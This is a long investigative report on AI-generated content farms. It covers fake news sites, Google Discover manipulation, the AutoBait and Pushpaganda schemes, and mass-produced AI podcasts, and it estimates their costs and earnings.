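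The company had specifically denied doing this. Brown Brothers Media's *Investing in Editorial Quality Across Our Network* described its writers as "real people with real expertise in their subject areas". When Futurism asked, the company admitted that before May 2026 its sites had used bylines "that did not identify real people", and that some of the biographies listed false credentials. "That was wrong," the company said. It said it had stopped using those bylines in May and had begun correcting or removing the older articles.

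Brown Brothers Media's new editorial framework forbids fabricated personas and false credentials, but it still permits a pen name as "an editorial device" in personal essays where one consistent voice suits the piece, provided the author page says so. A reader who arrives from a phone notification and never opens that page would take the essay for somebody's real experience. The framework credits most daily articles to an unnamed "editorial team", which at least avoids inventing a person.

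### One story under many headlines

Most of the company's traffic seemed to come from Google, and its articles often filled the top of Google News's personalized "For You" tab. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) attributes this success to two practices. The sites used extremely long, emotionally manipulative headlines, and they published many slightly different versions of the same story, which pushed other outlets' reporting down the page.

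Publishing near-copies makes sense when articles cost almost nothing. If each version has an independent chance p of being picked up by the feed, the chance that at least one of n versions succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 2%, 30 versions have a 45% chance of at least one success and, at 5 cents each, cost $1.50 in total. The versions are not independent, since a feed that rejects one may reject its near-copies too, but at this price even a small improvement in the odds is worthwhile.

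Long, emotional headlines are better evidence of what the feed rewarded, because they cost no more to produce than short, dull ones. A publisher that tracks the results of every article would probably have dropped the style if it did badly. Brown Brothers Media did track them. In *Content Growth Specialist*, an advert for a job in Singapore, the company asks the successful applicant to explain why each article "hit or missed" and to use the answer in the next week's list of ideas. The first line of the job description gives growing traffic as the main goal.

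Brown Brothers Media promised readers accurate headlines and no clickbait in its *Editorial Guidelines*. But because the company used clicks as its proxy metric, employees would have had trouble at the weekly review for losing traffic even if they had followed that rule, and no trouble for ignoring it if their traffic grew. The company therefore did not need to tell anyone to write manipulative headlines.

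The "For You" tab in Google News depends on what its user has read before, so reporters who had spent months opening the company's articles would naturally see more of them. Their screenshots prove that the articles could reach the top, but other readers may have seen them less often. The traffic estimates are stronger evidence that the feed was sending large numbers of ordinary readers to the articles.

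### What people still did

On paper, Brown Brothers Media used AI as a tool for human writers. Justin Brown's post gives a staff of more than 25 editors, writers, designers, developers and operators, and the company's framework says that AI helps with research and drafting while editors decide what to publish. The Singapore job advert describes most of the steps in a content farm's cycle as work for a person:

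- finding a topic in traffic data and social media trends
- writing an outline and a brief
- producing a first draft, with the company's own software "where useful"
- polishing the draft for publication
- checking how the article performed

Much of the output appeared to be entirely AI-generated, according to AV Club's account of the findings, and many articles were so carelessly produced that Harrison Dupré and Christian doubted anyone at the company had read them before publication. Much less is publicly known about what the remaining staff in Vietnam and the Philippines did after the dismissals.

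If the network published 5,000 articles a month and ten of the staff worked as full-time editors, both of which are guesses, each editor would have had to approve about 24 articles per working day, or one every 20 minutes. In that time an editor could read an article and fix its grammar, but not check its sources, let alone rewrite it.

The business news site Quartz publishes even faster under a single name. Waugh (2026) reports in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* that one person, who appears to use AI heavily, writes more than 50 stories a day there. That leaves under ten minutes for each story in an eight-hour day. Readers may learn little from even a genuine human byline about how much human work went into such an article.

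Brown Brothers Media's operation was therefore probably somewhere between human writers using AI and a scripted pipeline. People seem to have chosen the topics, at least in broad terms, and software did most of the writing. No evidence has emerged that an AI agent chose what to publish or ran any part of the business. The brothers negotiated the purchases, hired and dismissed staff, answered reporters' questions, and decided to stop when problems arose.

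### How it stopped

The company began deleting articles in large numbers after Futurism started its investigation, and many of the invented authors disappeared with them, including Chen and Whitfield. The company describes the deletions as part of a review it had begun in May. The investigation lasted for months, so the two may have overlapped, and it is unclear from the dates alone whether the reporters' questions prompted the deletions.

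Google gave Futurism only a generic comment before publication and did not seem to take any lasting action. Its rules against mass-produced pages were already in force, and more than a year earlier Brown Brothers Media had publicly credited Google for an audience of tens of millions. Space Daily was still publishing what Tangermann called "complete nonsense" four days after the main investigation appeared on 17 September 2026.

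Then the sites disappeared from Google News and became very hard to find in ordinary searches. Madata.GR's *Σκάνδαλο στην αμερικανική δημοσιογραφία με εταιρεία που αγόραζε site* (2026), a Greek summary of Futurism's reporting, says that by early October, a search for the exact name of one of the sites returned its social media accounts, mentions on other websites or unrelated organizations with the same name, but not the site itself.

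A site usually comes first in a search for its own name, even after an ordinary drop in the rankings, so this disappearance looks more like removal from Google's index, the stored pages from which it draws its results. Google may have removed the site as a penalty after the publicity, but site owners can also ask Google to leave their pages out.

The company had taken years to build its network, but by 30 September, within two weeks of the first article about the network, it had stopped publishing across all of it. The exact reason is unclear, but losing Google traffic would have been enough, since most of its visitors seemed to come from there. The exposure also threatened its dealings with advertisers and with anyone considering selling it another title.

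It is unclear whether the company has started publishing again. The best sign that it has is the editorial policy of Silicon Canals, which the company updated on 19 October, almost three weeks after the halt. The site now has two sections, one on technology and power and one on work and money. The policy allows AI to produce "much of an initial draft" and requires a member of the team to approve every article. The update may mean that the company planned to resume publishing, but it doesn't prove that new articles have appeared.

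The same page defines a named byline as "the person who approved publication under that name". This rules out another byline like Katherine Chen's, but it also allows someone who only approved a machine-written article to appear as its author. Most readers would assume that the person named had written it.

### An Iowa newspaper and three British sports sites

An old news title can cost much less than a six-figure sum. In February 2024, Kate Knibbs of Wired reported on the former website of the Clayton County Register, a small newspaper in north-eastern Iowa. Its new operator had filled it with AI-generated articles about the stock market. An amateur investor discovered the site when one of these articles appeared near the top of Google's news results for a pharmaceutical company.

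The operator in that case didn't need newspaper staff or a seller who had plans for the title's future. A web address is rented by the year, and once its owner stops paying, somebody else can register it and benefit from any links that still point there. One entrepreneur in Serbia did this on a much larger scale, running more than 2,000 such sites, including the former address of the Hong Kong newspaper Apple Daily and an official Vatican website, according to *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck*, a summary of Knibbs's series for a journalism award.

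Clickout Media, an online marketing company, bought titles that were still in business. *Spurious copyright claim sees second Press Gazette story removed from Google search* (Ponsford, 2026) reports that the company acquired three reputable British sports news sites and introduced AI-generated reporters, whose stories were full of errors and made-up information. Press Gazette, which covers the news industry, calls the company's method "parasite SEO" (search engine optimization), which means placing promotional pages on a site that earned its reputation through other work, so that the pages rank higher in search results.

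Parasite SEO usually earns commission instead of payments for advert views. A casino, for example, may pay a site for each new gambler who arrives through its links, and Clickout appears to earn much of its money from such gambling deals. If the casino paid $100 per customer (an invented figure), one customer would earn the site the same as 20,000 page views at $5 per thousand views. Such a site can do well with a small audience if it ranks highly when people search for somewhere to bet. The football stories are mainly there to make the site look like a working news outlet.

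In June 2026 an entity calling itself DRF Corp complained to Google that Press Gazette's article about the sports sites had copied its content word for word. The supposed original was an unrelated Reddit post about casinos outside GamStop, the British scheme that lets people bar themselves from online gambling. Google removed the article from its results within about a week of publication. It was the second time that year a false copyright claim had hidden Press Gazette's reporting on Clickout. It is not known who was behind DRF Corp.

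## AI-written site networks built for Google Discover

Brown Brothers Media and Clickout Media paid for publications that already had a reputation. Other operators start new sites, often dozens at a time, and count on Google's Discover feed to send them readers. The best evidence about them comes from France, where Jean-Marc Manach, an investigative journalist at the technology news site Next, has been listing AI-generated news sites since early 2024.

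### From 75 sites to 15,000

Manach came across the first sites through Google Alerts, a service that emails people about new pages on a chosen subject. The alerts kept leading him to publications he had never heard of, whose journalists turned out not to exist. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that the sites' articles were either translations from outlets such as Politico or AI paraphrases of other journalists' work. Manach's students helped him at first, and fact-checkers from the newspaper Libération joined later.

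| Date | Sites on Next's list |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | about 75 |
| September 2024 | more than 250 |
| December 2024 | more than 500 |
| February 2025 | 1,000 |
| July 2025 | more than 4,000 |
| December 2025 | 8,900 |
| July 2026 | nearly 15,000 |

Jordaan gives the figures up to February 2025. The next figure comes from *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms* (Waugh, 2025). The December 2025 figure comes from *Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA* (Krug and Manach, 2025), a presentation by Manach and Bertrand Krug of the audience-measurement company Médiamétrie.

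Part of this growth must come from better searching, because finding one site often leads to the rest of its owner's sites. Manach checks who registered a site's address and which advertising account it uses. Operators often put the same account number on every site to collect the income in one place, and anyone can read that number in the page's code. He also looks at how many articles each author publishes and at what hours, whether the author exists anywhere else, and whether the publisher named in the legal notice is a real media company. He doesn't use AI-text classifiers because he finds that they too often mistake human writing for AI writing and the reverse.

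No single clue proves much. Manach keeps the full list secret so that operators don't abandon their addresses and become harder to track, so outsiders can't work out how often he is wrong. Next's broad definition also includes sites that are only partly AI-generated. NewsGuard, which counts AI content farms with little or no human supervision, had found 3,749 in 16 languages by the time Next had listed 15,000 in French alone.

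In November 2025, a French press commission gave the local news site Varactu.fr official press status for only six months, because it suspected heavy use of AI but had no reliable way to prove it. The site published far more than its small staff seemed able to write, and the newspaper Var Matin accused it of rewriting exclusives within minutes. Varactu.fr replied that it used AI only to improve presentation. According to a French Senate report, *Rapport d'information* (Lafon, Evren and Robert, 2026), the commission refused to renew the status in May 2026 on the grounds that AI had written the articles and the site did no real journalistic work.

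Manach told Jordaan that fewer than 300 publishers, mostly one-person or very small businesses, had launched over 75% of the sites. About 100 of them run more than 20 sites each, and he mentions networks of over 10,000 sites. If the list includes a network of that size, one operator could account for two thirds of it.

Such enormous networks exist mainly to sell links. A business may pay for links from hundreds of apparently independent news sites to rise in search rankings, so these sites can earn money without any readers. Sites that depend on advertising need readers, but few have attracted many. By December 2025, only 251 of the 8,900 sites on the list, or 2.8%, had ever appeared among the 1,000 sites that Discover recommended most.

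Those 251 still made up a noticeable part of the feed. Manach estimates that almost 20% of Discover's top 1,000 sites in France were AI-generated in the summer of 2025. Waugh lists false stories the feed recommended, including reports that banknotes would disappear from October 2025, that grandparents could no longer give money to their grandchildren, that the government would raid savings accounts to pay for the war in Ukraine, and that there was a giant dodo-like predator under the Antarctic ice.

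### Why a feed suits short-lived sites

Google Discover shows people articles without waiting for a query. It picks them based on what each user has searched for and done in other apps, so an article about changes to inheritance tax can reach people who had no intention of reading about the subject. Through a search engine, the same article can reach only people who look up inheritance tax that week, and it has to compete with every older page on the subject, many of them on sites that other sites have linked to for years. Discover also favours recent articles, which removes much of an older site's advantage.

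*Google Discover Architecture* (Yesilyurt, 2026) puts Discover's audience at hundreds of millions of people a day and describes its internal workings as largely opaque. But recommendation feeds generally show an article to some users and use their reactions to decide whether to show it to more. Suppose a feed shows each new article to 1,000 people, and then to ten times as many whenever at least 5% of them click, for up to four rounds. An article that 6% of people click gets 60 visits in the first round, then 600, 6,000 and 60,000. An article that 4% click gets 40 visits and is not shown again. If the only difference between the two is a slightly more alarming headline, that headline has brought in over 1,600 times as many visits, all from people who clicked before they could judge the article.

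Traffic from a feed tends to arrive in bursts, and a site can profit from one burst before anyone at Google has looked at it. Suppose a site runs for three weeks. Its domain and hosting cost $22, and it publishes 700 articles a week at 5 cents each. It earns $5 per thousand page views. One article catches on in the second week and two in the third, and then Google removes the site from Discover and its traffic stops.

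| | Views that week | Income so far | Costs so far | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 1,000 | $5 | $57 | –$52 |
| Week 2 | 60,000 | $305 | $92 | $213 |
| Week 3 | 120,000 | $905 | $127 | $778 |

Google has caught the site, but the operator is still $778 ahead if the advertising network pays out. Had Google acted after one week, the operator would have lost $52. Even a certain penalty therefore does little to discourage this business if it comes two weeks late.

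Most sites will never have a successful article, but the operator can afford many failures. Seven sites that run for the full three weeks and earn nothing cost $889, which a single success covers. If the operator gives up on any site without readers after one week, each failure costs $57, and one success pays for 13 of them. It therefore makes sense to start many sites at once and care little about any of them, which fits Waugh's report that operators often move to new addresses once exposed.

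Even one success in 14, or about 7%, is a better rate than the 2.8% of Next's sites that reached Discover's top 1,000. But this comparison is too harsh on Next's sites, because many were built to sell links and a site can earn $905 while ranking far below the top 1,000.

### What the sites earned

One operator described the job to Next as "gruger Google pour faire du fric", roughly "conning Google to make cash". Manach says Discover has let some sites earn hundreds or thousands of dollars a day, mostly from adverts placed through Google's AdSense. He also says two operators made more than $2 million in three months from one English-language site, but he didn't name the site, and no financial accounts are public.

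Médiamétrie's audience figures offer a rough check. The company records the browsing of a panel of 20,000 people, who visited 186 of the Discover sites on Next's list between January and October 2025. In October, these sites together had about 4.4 million page views a day in France. At $5 per thousand views, they would earn around $22,000 a day in total, or an average of $117 per site.

Traffic varied widely around the average. About 87% of the sites had fewer than 250,000 visitors a month, while six had more than two million. The biggest publisher reached 7.3 million people across its sites, nearly half of everyone who visited any site in the group. It is therefore plausible that a few publishers earned thousands of dollars a day, but not that dozens did at once, unless they were paid far more than $5 per thousand views.

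The $2 million site is harder to explain, because at the same rate it would have needed 400 million page views in three months. That is about 4.4 million a day, as many as all 186 French sites combined. The English-speaking market is much larger and American advertisers often pay more, so the claim isn't impossible. At $20 per thousand views, the site would have needed only 1.1 million views a day.

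Manach attributes that success to Google's system counting anger as interest. People stayed on a deceptive article to examine it and write complaints to the publisher, and the system counted the extra time as a sign that they liked it. If so, reading time can mislead as a proxy metric in the same way clicks can. But this is an inference about a system that Google keeps mostly private, and reading time can't fully explain these sites' success, because visitors to the French ones spent an average of 25 seconds on a page, compared with 68 seconds on news sites in general.

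The audience has kept growing. The sites had 15.7 million visitors in October 2025, about a quarter of the French population. By April 2026 they had 23 million, or almost 40%, according to *Les sites d'information générés par l'IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026), by GESTE, Médiamétrie and Next. GESTE is an association of French online publishers, which compete with these sites for readers and advertising. The April figure covers 232 sites instead of 186, including some recommended by Microsoft's news portal MSN, so part of the increase comes from counting more sites. Anyone who opened a single page during the month, even by accident, counts as a visitor.

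People aged 50 or over make up about three quarters of the daily audience, which may be one reason for the many stories about savings and grandchildren. In April 2026, more than 60% of the traffic came from Google, down from 77% in October, and 17% came from Facebook's owner, Meta. The Google figures don't separate Discover from ordinary search.

### What Google did

Google told Waugh in July 2025 that its systems kept "the vast majority" of mass-produced, low-quality content out of Discover. That can be true even when a fifth of the top 1,000 sites are AI-generated, because so many articles are produced that even a small share getting through leaves plenty to recommend. Google also did not object to AI writing in itself. 404 Media's *Google News Is Boosting Garbage AI-Generated Articles*, from January 2024, quotes the company's position that it doesn't focus on whether a person or an AI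 produced an article.

In February 2026 Google changed how Discover ranks articles. *Discover Core Update 2026* (Julien, 2026) describes the change as favouring local content and penalizing clickbait. The French sites still had a larger measured audience in April than in October 2025. This is only weak evidence that the update failed, because the list of measured sites had grown and the change may not have fully reached French users by April.

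A more direct step came on the night of 3 November 2026, when nine large French sites disappeared from Discover. Le Fil IA's *Google déréférence 9 des plus gros sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026) summarizes Next's report on the removals. Le Fil IA states that AI agents write its summaries and that no human reads them before publication. According to this summary, the nine sites supplied about 2% of the articles that Discover showed in France. Eight of them regularly appeared in a top ten of AI-generated news sites kept by 1492.vision, which tracks the feed.

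All nine sites belonged to known companies in the press industry. Three belonged to Reworld Media, a large magazine publisher, and one to another press group. The other five belonged to SICESI, a subcontractor of the newspapers Ouest-France and 20 Minutes, and four of those used web addresses under the newspapers' own names. In an email to one of the publishers, Google accused it of scaled content abuse, Google's term for making many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, and of cloaking, which means showing Google's software a different page from the one readers see. The publishers have to thoroughly rework their content before they can ask for another review.

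These publishers have more to lose than the owner of the three-week site, because a newspaper can't easily give up its name and start again at another address. That gives it a strong reason to fix the problem. An operator with 50 interchangeable sites can replace a lost one for little more than the price of a new web address.

### AutoBait, a network that exposed its own prompts

In March 2026, DoubleVerify, a company that checks where adverts appear on behalf of advertisers, reported a network of more than 200 sites that it named AutoBait. Each looked like an independent lifestyle blog, but they all carried the same AI-generated articles and images. The operators had also left the instructions for their language model in code that every visitor's browser downloads. Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026), in *DV Exclusive*, published those instructions, which give an unusually clear view of a scripted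 pipeline:

1. The pipeline takes a title, a length for the summary and a number of slides, and inserts them into a fixed prompt.
2. A language model writes a summary and then the slides, each with a headline of four to seven words and a paragraph of 50 to 70 words.
3. A second prompt turns each slide into a detailed description of a picture.
4. An image generator, Flux 1.1 Pro, produces the picture for 4 cents.
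5. The site publishes the slides with up to eight adverts on each.

The prompt tells the model to put the most shocking slides first and to "inject real emotion (fear, anger, shock, relief)" into the text. Its sample headlines describe symptoms, such as "A sore that won't heal". The pictures must look like casual phone photos, and if one needs a person, the default is a tired or frustrated woman over 30 with messy hair.

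The prompt for these articles contains no instruction to be accurate, even though the examples are about possible signs of cancer. The prompt for the network's trivia quizzes includes one, perhaps because players notice wrong answers. The quiz prompt requires 100 questions, each with a field for the correct answer, but also exactly three such fields in total, so it seems nobody checked it very carefully. The exposed code starts from a finished title, so it doesn't show whether a person or another program chose the subjects.

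An article could have as many as 56 slides, which would cost $2.24 at 4 cents a picture. That is much more than the 5 cents assumed earlier for a plain article, but the page also holds far more adverts. A reader who clicks through ten slides sees 80 adverts, which earn the publisher about 22 cents at the $2.72 per thousand impressions used earlier. About ten such readers would cover the cost of the page. The adverts also change every few seconds, so slower readers see more of them and earn the publisher more.

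Nagornov and colleagues call everything above the production cost "pure margin", but this leaves out the cost of attracting readers, which is often the main expense for a made-for-advertising site. AutoBait may have gained some of its visitors at no extra cost through the domains it used. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) reports that many of these domains had belonged to real sites whose owners let the registration lapse, including one connected with a financial blogger who had died. AutoBait took over old reputations much as Brown Brothers Media did, but without having to pay a seller.

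DoubleVerify says the network generated tens of millions of advert impressions. At $2.72 per thousand, 50 million impressions would bring in $136,000, or less than $700 for each of 200 sites. Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites* reports a DoubleVerify estimate similar in scale for another scheme, in which adverts showing AI-generated "girlfriends" led people to pages full of adverts. One such network could earn in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, by that estimate.

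DoubleVerify sells a product called AI SlopStopper and recommends it in the same article that describes AutoBait, so it benefits if advertisers are worried. The published prompts are still strong evidence of how the pages were made, but DoubleVerify's impression count is harder to check independently. AutoBait is separate from Synthetic Echo, another network of more than 200 mostly AI-generated sites that DoubleVerify reported in January 2025. PPC Land lists some of Synthetic Echo's addresses, such as nbcsportz.com and cbsnewz.com, which imitated well-known broadcasters.

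### Pushpaganda and the step from adverts to scams

Pushpaganda, a scheme named by the security company HUMAN, did more direct harm than AutoBait, which wasted readers' time and may have needlessly alarmed them about a mole. HUMAN's *Satori Threat Intelligence Alert* (Abel, Parthasarathy and colleagues) describes the scheme, which The Hacker News (2026) covered in April. Pushpaganda used 113 web addresses and began with users in India before spreading to Australia, the United States and other countries.

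The first step was an AI-generated article in Discover, often about money, such as a $1,390 payment from the IRS, or about an impossibly good $100 phone. Readers who opened it immediately saw a request to allow notifications, and many clicked "Allow" just to get to the article. Their phones then showed alarming messages, including fake arrest warrants, false bank deposits and missed calls from "Mom". Tapping one opened another of the operators' sites, which asked for permission to send more notifications.

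Some of the sites also had buttons, with labels such as "Claim Now", that opened a new tab. While the reader looked at the new tab, the old one cycled through the operators' other pages and loaded adverts on each. Advertisers paid for adverts that nobody could see, and the extra page views made the sites' readers appear unusually loyal.

Charging advertisers for adverts in a hidden tab is fraud, because nobody sees them. Low-quality advertising, such as a silly slideshow, at least reaches a real person who chose to be there. The fake warrants also deceive visitors, who may end up on a page that tries to take their money. Some of the adverts on these sites were themselves fraudulent, with AI-generated videos of celebrities or doctors endorsing products. The operators could therefore profit from the same visitor twice, first through advertising and then through a scam.

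In the peak week, HUMAN counted about 240 million bid requests from the sites. A bid request only offers an advertising slot for sale, and a site can offer the same slot through several exchanges at once. HUMAN doesn't estimate what the operators earned, but if one request in ten led to a paid advert at $2.72 per thousand, the week's income would have been about $65,000. HUMAN sells protection against this kind of fraud, so a large count of requests is good for its business.

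Abel and colleagues could not tell whether the operators had manipulated Discover's rankings or paid for their place in the feed. HUMAN gave Google the full list of addresses, and Google confirmed it had deployed a fix to keep such content out of Discover. But a browser keeps accepting notifications from a site until its user blocks them, so the operators could still reach everyone who had already clicked "Allow".

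## Inception Point AI: thousands of machine-made podcasts

Inception Point AI, a podcast company in Los Angeles, told reporters that its presenters were software, whereas many of the French sites credited their articles to journalists who did not exist. Its chief executive, Jeanine Wright, used to be chief operating officer of the podcast studio Wondery. According to Triton Digital, the idea came from a show called Covid 411, in which co-founder William Corbin read the daily update from the CDC, the American public health agency, into a microphone. The show was popular and cost very little to make.

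In September 2025, The Hollywood Reporter published the figures that made the company well known. It had about 5,000 shows, released about 3,000 episodes a week at a cost of $1 each, and made a profit on an episode once about 20 people had listened. Other outlets, including Gizmodo, repeated these figures, all of which came from the company.

Other reporting roughly supports the first two. Indicator, a publication about online deception, found 4,749 of the company's shows listed on Spreaker, the service that hosts them. Gizmodo's *More Than a Third of All New Podcasts Are AI-Generated* cites a later Bloomberg figure of 877 new episodes in 48 hours, or about 3,070 a week. By then the company had 10,000 active shows, so the average show released an episode about once every three weeks. Some came out daily, such as the surf reports for Los Angeles and Honolulu that Quartz lists, so many others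 must have released very few episodes.

### How an episode was made

Interviews with Wright, mainly in TheWrap's *An AI Podcasting Machine Is Churning Out 3,000 Episodes a Week*, describe the production process:

1. Software scans the internet for subjects that people are looking for and gives the staff a list of ideas.
2. The staff choose from the list and generally avoid subjects that language models handle badly.
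3. A staff member assigns the topic to one of about 120 invented presenters, such as the nature enthusiast Nigel Thistledown.
4. Language models write the script from material online, and several models check it against each other for invented facts.
5. A synthetic voice reads the script.
6. The episode goes out through Spreaker, which fills the advertising slots automatically.

Generating an episode took about an hour, and the whole process took about a day. Some series needed less human involvement. For the biography shows, a program picked people in the news and produced a new episode when something happened to them.

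Corrine reports 125 AI agents in *Inside the AI talent agency launching 3,000 podcast episodes a week*, but little is known about how freely they could act. Most of the operation looks like a scripted pipeline, with people choosing the new shows. The biography series came closer to having an agent decide what to make.

The company had eight employees, four of whom worked on content, according to Podnews' *The podcast factory making 3,000 episodes a week*. Those four chose subjects, designed the presenters' personalities and listened to episodes about politics or breaking news before release. They could not have listened to every episode. Indicator's reporter heard 19 episodes lasting 202 minutes in total, or almost 11 minutes each. At that length, a week's 3,000 episodes would run to more than 530 hours, which would take 13 people listening full time. Wright said in Podcast Business Journal's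 *Jeanine Wright* that nobody heard the overwhelming majority of episodes before they came out.

### Can 20 listeners pay for an episode?

The profit formula for websites also works for podcasts, with downloads in place of page views. If 20 downloads cover a cost of $1, each download has to bring in 5 cents, or $50 per thousand. That is a high rate, since an advert read by a popular human presenter often sells for around $20 per thousand downloads, and automatically inserted adverts usually sell for less. An episode could reach $50 by carrying five adverts that each earn the company $10 per thousand, but five half-minute adverts are a lot for an 11-minute programme.

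Bloomberg's *Startup CEO Vows to Keep Mass Publishing AI Podcasts* (2025) gives the break-even point as 20 impressions instead of 20 listeners. Each advert would then have to earn 5 cents to cover a $1 episode. This is about 14 times the average open-auction price in ANA's sample, though audio adverts may sell for more. The claim is easier to believe if an episode costs less than $1. Hume AI, which supplied voice technology to the company, puts the cost at "$1 or less". At 30 cents an episode, 20 listeners would be enough if adverts earned $15 per thousand listeners.

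The average episode had more than 20 listeners anyway. TheWrap reports 12 million downloads for about 175,000 episodes, or just under 70 each.

| Income per thousand downloads | Downloads needed to recover $1 | Result for an episode with 70 downloads |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 200 | 65-cent loss |
| $15 | 67 | 5-cent profit |
| $25 | 40 | 75-cent profit |
| $50 | 20 | $2.50 profit |

So the company could plausibly have recovered its production costs across the whole catalogue, even if 20 listeners were too few to cover the cost of any one episode. The download figures probably overstate the AI shows' audience a little. Wright says staff voiced much of the early material, and podcast apps can download episodes that nobody plays.

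But the $1 can't include salaries. At 3,000 episodes a week, $1 an episode comes to $156,000 a year, which is less than $20,000 for each of the eight employees even if everything else were free. If each employee cost $100,000 a year (a guess), salaries would add more than $5 to the cost of every episode, and an episode with 70 downloads would need almost $90 in ad revenue per thousand downloads to break even.

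The company's total advertising income was probably small too. Even at the implied $50 per thousand, 12 million downloads would have earned $600,000 over about two years, or $180,000 at $15 per thousand.

### Shows for very small audiences

Wright's main argument for the company is that it can serve people the podcast industry ignores. At $15 per thousand downloads, a human team that spends $500 on an episode would need more than 33,000 downloads to break even, which rules out a daily pollen report for one city. An episode that costs $1 would need only 67 downloads. Someone with hay fever may be happy to hear the correct pollen count from a synthetic voice.

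The same arithmetic gives the company little reason to improve its shows. If an editor costs $30 an hour, each hour spent on an episode has to bring in 2,000 extra downloads to cover the expense. Few episodes about knitting could gain that many from better editing, so it makes more financial sense to spend the $30 on 30 more episodes. The low break-even point that makes small subjects affordable to cover also makes it hard to justify checking the episodes' claims.

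Some of the episodes that Indicator's reporter heard contained sudden groans, randomly repeated words and sentences that made no sense. The rest mostly repeated basic facts, with many metaphors. Wright admits that much of the early work "really sucks" and that some later episodes may not be good either, but says that the quality has improved. Steve Goldstein, who knows Wright from the podcast industry, points out in *The Tsunami of AI Content* that plenty of podcasts made by people are slop as well. However, Inception Point publishes 3,000 episodes a week, far more than a human podcaster usually does.

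Wright told the Los Angeles Times, in a report quoted by Slashdot, that the company accounted for 1% of all podcasts published in some weeks. Its effect on a particular search can be much larger. Podcast apps have fairly crude search functions, so the company named its shows with words that people were likely to type, such as "Whales" for a show about whales. This helps listeners find the subject, but a bad programme can match their search as well as a good one.

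### An hour after a killing

The conservative activist Charlie Kirk was shot dead in September 2025, and within an hour Inception Point AI had released a show about his life and death. Wright told Podcast Business Journal that the company soon had three of the top five results for Kirk's name on Apple and Spotify, ahead of the Daily Mail, and presented this as meeting a need the industry had been too slow to meet.

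People want information after such an event, but a new show can add little to what reporters have already published, and early reports are often wrong. Wright says staff listened to these episodes before releasing them. Listening can catch a tasteless joke, which Wright considers a real risk with presenters designed to have a sense of humour, but checking facts takes longer. The company released another episode within 15 minutes of the suspect's arrest. If it was as long as the ones Indicator heard, listening to it would have left about four minutes for all other work, including checking facts.

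The company normally avoided hard news for these reasons, but its software flagged Kirk as a trending topic, and the staff made several more shows after the first episode drew an audience. The same measure of demand that led the company to harmless subjects such as whales also led it to cover Kirk's killing, and higher demand left less time to check anything.

### Disclosure and what listeners think

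The company now says in its show notes and at the start of episodes that the presenters are AI. In September 2025, Podnews picked a show at random, *Knitting* with Lila "Crafty" Walker, and found no disclosure, although reviewers had worked out that the presenter was AI. Wright said the company had needed time to build a way to update so many episodes at once. Wright called disclosure the industry standard, while TheWrap reported that Apple Podcasts, Spotify and YouTube did not require it.

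According to Wright, very few listeners leave after the disclosure. If accurate, this is useful evidence because it records behaviour instead of opinions. But the company has not published the data, and someone who hears the disclosure, finishes a four-minute episode and never comes back would not count as leaving. Wright also cites a survey in which 92% of YouTube creators said they use AI. Many of them may use it only for a thumbnail or a title, and the survey did not cover their audiences.

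Slashdot quotes Megan Lazovick of Edison Research, which surveys podcast audiences, as saying that many people see it as a breach of trust when AI replaces a presenter's own reading. But her comment concerns presenters to whom listeners already feel connected. The same listeners might not mind an artificial voice on a surf report that never had a human presenter, so Lazovick and Wright could both be right.

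Advertisers matter more to the company's income. Wright said that none had ever complained, but many may not have known that their adverts were running on these shows, because programmatic advertising places adverts through automatic auctions. The company's website named iHeartRadio as an advertising partner, but iHeart representatives told TheWrap that they were unfamiliar with the company. Jason Saldanha of the podcast network PRX told the Los Angeles Times that AI podcasts would not attract premium advertising rates. Del Colliano, in *The Fake AI Podcast Boom*, calls the business "programmatic ad arbitrage dressed up as scale", meaning that it makes audio for less than it earns from the adverts.

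### From 10,000 shows to 300

The company stopped trying to earn money from its podcasts in 2026. By late September, only 300 shows were still active, according to Podnews' *Was Inception Point AI just a PR stunt?* (2026). Wright had said in an interview that some of the publicity was "a PR strategy to get attention", but told Podnews that the catalogue itself was never a stunt. In the same interview, Wright defined AI slop as the work of people who make "as much content as they can with as little expense as possible" and live off the difference. Inception Point's output of 3,000 episodes a week at $1 each closely fits that definition.

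The company has not given a clear reason for the retreat, and neither Apple nor Spotify is known to have removed the network. Low income is a likely explanation, since 70 downloads per episode could pay for the software but hardly for the staff. Investors may have been a better source of money than listeners, though the evidence is only one entry in a funding database. Startup Intros (2026) lists a $5.1 million investment in January 2026, more than eight times what the first 12 million downloads would have earned even at $50 per thousand.

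The company now calls itself Liquid Studios and turns other publishers' podcasts into videos. It charges $10 per finished minute, according to Liquid Studios (2026), so a five-minute bulletin costs $50. In October it ran a one-week trial with Podnews, whose editor, James Cridland, had reported critically on the old business. Cridland still wrote and read the bulletin, the videos contained no AI-generated pictures, and a person reviewed each one before publication. The company can afford that review at $50 a video, and its fee doesn't depend on how many people watch.

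Others have continued with the original idea. Podnews' *More fake shows on the way, as Meta’s Muse gets into podcasting* (2026) found more than 20 shows made with Muse, an assistant Meta released in September that can research, voice and host a podcast by itself. A much larger operator, Ibnul Jaif Farabi, makes more than 2,000 podcasts a day, including those of the sports network Beatline, apparently for 5 cents each. Podnews' *An AI slopcaster returns* (2026) reports that none of these podcasts disclose the use of AI.

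Farabi's network had 158,208 downloads in 30 days. If it published 2,000 episodes a day, that is fewer than three downloads per episode. The network would still break even at about $19 per thousand downloads because the episodes are so cheap to make. But since Podnews reported in April that Farabi was cloning popular podcasts, he has been unable to sign up with any hosting company that shares advertising income. Beatline now runs on Farabi's own hosting and asks listeners for donations.

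## AI pictures and videos paid for by Facebook, YouTube and TikTok

Facebook, YouTube and TikTok each show the posts, sell the adverts and decide who gets paid on their own platforms, whereas website owners and podcasters can move to another advertising network or host if one drops them. The platforms also set the formula for payments, and operators soon learn what it rewards.

### A bonus for likes on Facebook

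By 2024 Facebook users were seeing a lot of strange AI-generated pictures, such as Jesus merged with a shrimp. In *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* (2024), Jason Koebler, a co-founder of 404 Media, found that Facebook itself was paying people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines for this material. It paid them through its performance bonus, which was based on the reactions their posts got.

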